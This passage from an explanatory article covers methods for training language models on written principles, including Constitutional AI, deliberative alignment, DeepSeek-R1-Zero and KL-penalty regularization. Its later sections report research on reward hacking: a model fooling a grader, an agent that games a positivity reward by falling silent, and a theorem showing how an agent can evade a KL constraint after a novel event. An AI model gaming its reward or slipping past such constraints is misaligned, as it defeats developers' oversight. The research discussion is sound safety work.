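1. A model that is already helpful answers a request meant to elicit something harmful.
2. The program shows the model its answer and a randomly chosen principle, and asks for a critique.
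3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique. The program can repeat these two steps with other principles.
4. A pretrained model trains on the rewritten answers, without the principles.

In the second stage, the trained model writes two answers to each request, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, whose scores are the reward for reinforcement learning.

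The principles replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The original helpful model had been trained on people's ratings, and people also supplied the helpfulness labels in the preference data. The prompts for critiques and revisions also contained worked examples, because the model sometimes confused the two tasks.

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024, for models that reason at length before they answer:

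1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant part of a safety specification. It reasons about how the specification applies and then answers.
2. A judge model that can read the specification scores the results, and the program discards the poor ones.
3. The model trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not the specification itself. This is a form of context distillation.
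4. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score for the answer is the reward. The judge does not see the reasoning at this stage, so training does not directly reward reasoning for looking good.

A model trained this way can recall the specification and reason about it when given a new kind of request. The original Constitutional AI method trains the model only on the finished answers.

Both methods use the text first to produce data and then to produce a reward. Written rules for cart-pole could be used only to produce data. A constitution describes what makes an answer good as well as what to do, so it is partly a written reward, which the judge converts into numerical scores.

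Anthropic still trains its Claude models on a constitution. The January 2026 version is long and explains the reasons behind its guidance. Anthropic reports that Claude models use it to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, revised several times in 2025, combines rules with sample conversations that show better and worse replies.

### Reinforcement learning without example answers

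DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The model's written instructions, in a short template, were to reason first and then answer. Simple programs checked whether the answer was correct and in the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The starting score matters a great deal. If a model solves each problem 15.6% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed. Pretraining on human writing had already made the model likely to find correct solutions within a group of attempts before it earned any reward.

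Liu, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek's pretrained model sometimes reconsidered its own answers before any reinforcement learning. That same year, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, the same training on a number puzzle, and the Qwen model improved far more. The Llama model caught up after it first trained on examples of checking and backtracking, and examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as those with correct ones. The examples apparently helped by making useful behaviour common enough for rewards to strengthen it.

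R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek went back to demonstrations and began training its main model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of example answers. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the AIME after reinforcement learning without examples, and 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

### How far the text replaces demonstrations

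Written instructions reduce the need for new demonstrations because language models have already learned from demonstrations during pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate a huge amount of human writing, and Sriraman and colleagues note that researchers often treat this text as expert demonstrations. When someone writes "be honest" in a constitution, the model interprets the instruction using what it learned from many earlier uses of "honest". A ProLoNet doesn't need this background because its designer sets the meaning of each check directly.

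Askell and colleagues found clear evidence that written instructions need a capable model to be a useful policy. Adding their prompt made small models worse at programming tests but improved the results of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

A specification also leaves some cases open. Askell and colleagues point out that helpfulness to a user conflicts with harmlessness to others when the user wants help with something harmful. The words "helpful" and "harmless" don't determine which should take priority in a given case. In 2025, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave twelve leading models a large set of requests that forced a choice between two values. The models' responses differed sharply in more than 70,000 cases, and these disagreements often indicated contradictions or gaps in the developers' specifications.

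An example can settle such a case by showing which value should take priority. But it doesn't explain why, so a model may respond wrongly when the details change. This is a good reason to publish both written instructions and examples, as OpenAI does.

### Principles and examples compared

*Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a general instruction with example solutions under the same training. A small student model had to translate logic puzzles from English into formulas, which a program then solved. The student wrote its own translations, and a larger teacher model scored them. Depending on the condition, the teacher saw either the correct formulas for each puzzle or a few sentences of instruction that were the same for every puzzle.

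The researchers wrote the instructions after studying the student's mistakes. On one dataset, for example, 31% of the student's attempts translated "either A or B, but not both" as an ordinary "or", so the researchers wrote an instruction to use the symbol for an exclusive "or".

On new puzzles from the training dataset, teachers given the solution and teachers given an instruction produced similar results overall. On puzzles from a different dataset, the instruction did better in seven of eight comparisons, by 4 to 17 percentage points. A likely explanation is that a teacher with the solution relies on information that the student will never have, while the instruction applies equally well to new puzzles.

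This is good evidence that a short written rule can teach more than 1,200 worked solutions can, but the task suited rules unusually well. The same formatting conventions applied to all three datasets, and one sentence could explain how to fix each common mistake. On the dataset with the fewest formatting mistakes and the most mistakes about meaning, the correct formulas worked better than written rules for new puzzles of the same kind. Both conditions also needed a capable teacher, so neither shows what rules or examples could do without one.

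### Staying close to an imitation

After training a model on principles or examples, developers often use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty offers limited protection if the reward is flawed. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the model that best balances reward against the penalty gives equally rewarded answers the same relative probabilities as the starting model did.

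Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time, fools the grader 1% of the time and fails otherwise. With a reward of 1 for passing and a KL penalty, weighted by β = 0.2, for departing from the starting policy, the optimal policy solves the problem honestly 86% of the time and fools the grader 9% of the time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states that the penalty needs a good starting policy.

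Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an apparently good starting policy can fail if it only imitates people whom the developers trust. Suppose those people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because the data can't rule it out. The people's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time can have zero divergence from the imitator, yet its divergence from the people is infinite.

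Their main theorem describes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. Each explanation has a slightly longer version that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts actions that maximise the reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the longer version is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

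After the event, an agent can therefore switch to maximising the reward, which adds about 20 bits, or 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the KL divergence. This increase occurs only once, however long the agent continues. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the agent's starting policy. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the agent could depart from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

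With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student's replies then became empty too, and each counted as neutral, earning half a point. Silence used many nats at first, but once it was an established pattern, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. An automated judge preferred conversations by the original model 89% of the time. With 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently, and the judge preferred the original model 85% of the time.

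The average divergence in the 20-nat case was only about 0.08 nats per token, which might look harmless in a training log, so Cohen and colleagues recommend monitoring the total divergence. Their experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to a simple, unwanted pattern with little divergence. It doesn't test the ideal imitator in the theorem, and the unwanted pattern was far from catastrophic.

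They propose a more cautious imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted people. If three plausible models give an action 20%, 5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. Where the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large model, and using it would require a human oracle again, although the requests for help should become rarer over time.

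Rules written as a program avoid the gap between an imitator and the trusted policy, because the program can supply its exact probabilities. A constitution lacks this advantage because a language model has to interpret it. Exact probabilities prevent only imitation errors, and the rules themselves may still be wrong in a new situation.

One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, replied to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance. Another commenter thinks rewards extend to new situations better than descriptions of normal behaviour. People can reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if no person would have taken the same steps. This is a strong reply for tasks where success is easy to recognise, but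 the silent teacher is an example of what can happen when the reward measures the wrong thing.

A participant in another forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suspects that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans. If so, a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead to an exploit. The participant offers this as an intuition, but it fits the theorem, in which one early departure can change everything that follows.

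Developers can also guard against errors in the reward by having several reward models score each answer and training on a pessimistic combination of the scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes work that uses this method, and Coste and colleagues found that it reduced reward hacking. The method is practical now, but it cannot catch a flaw that all the reward models share.

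Leaving out reinforcement learning would avoid the problem, because a pure imitator has no reward to exploit, but it would also leave the imitator without a reward to improve from. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.
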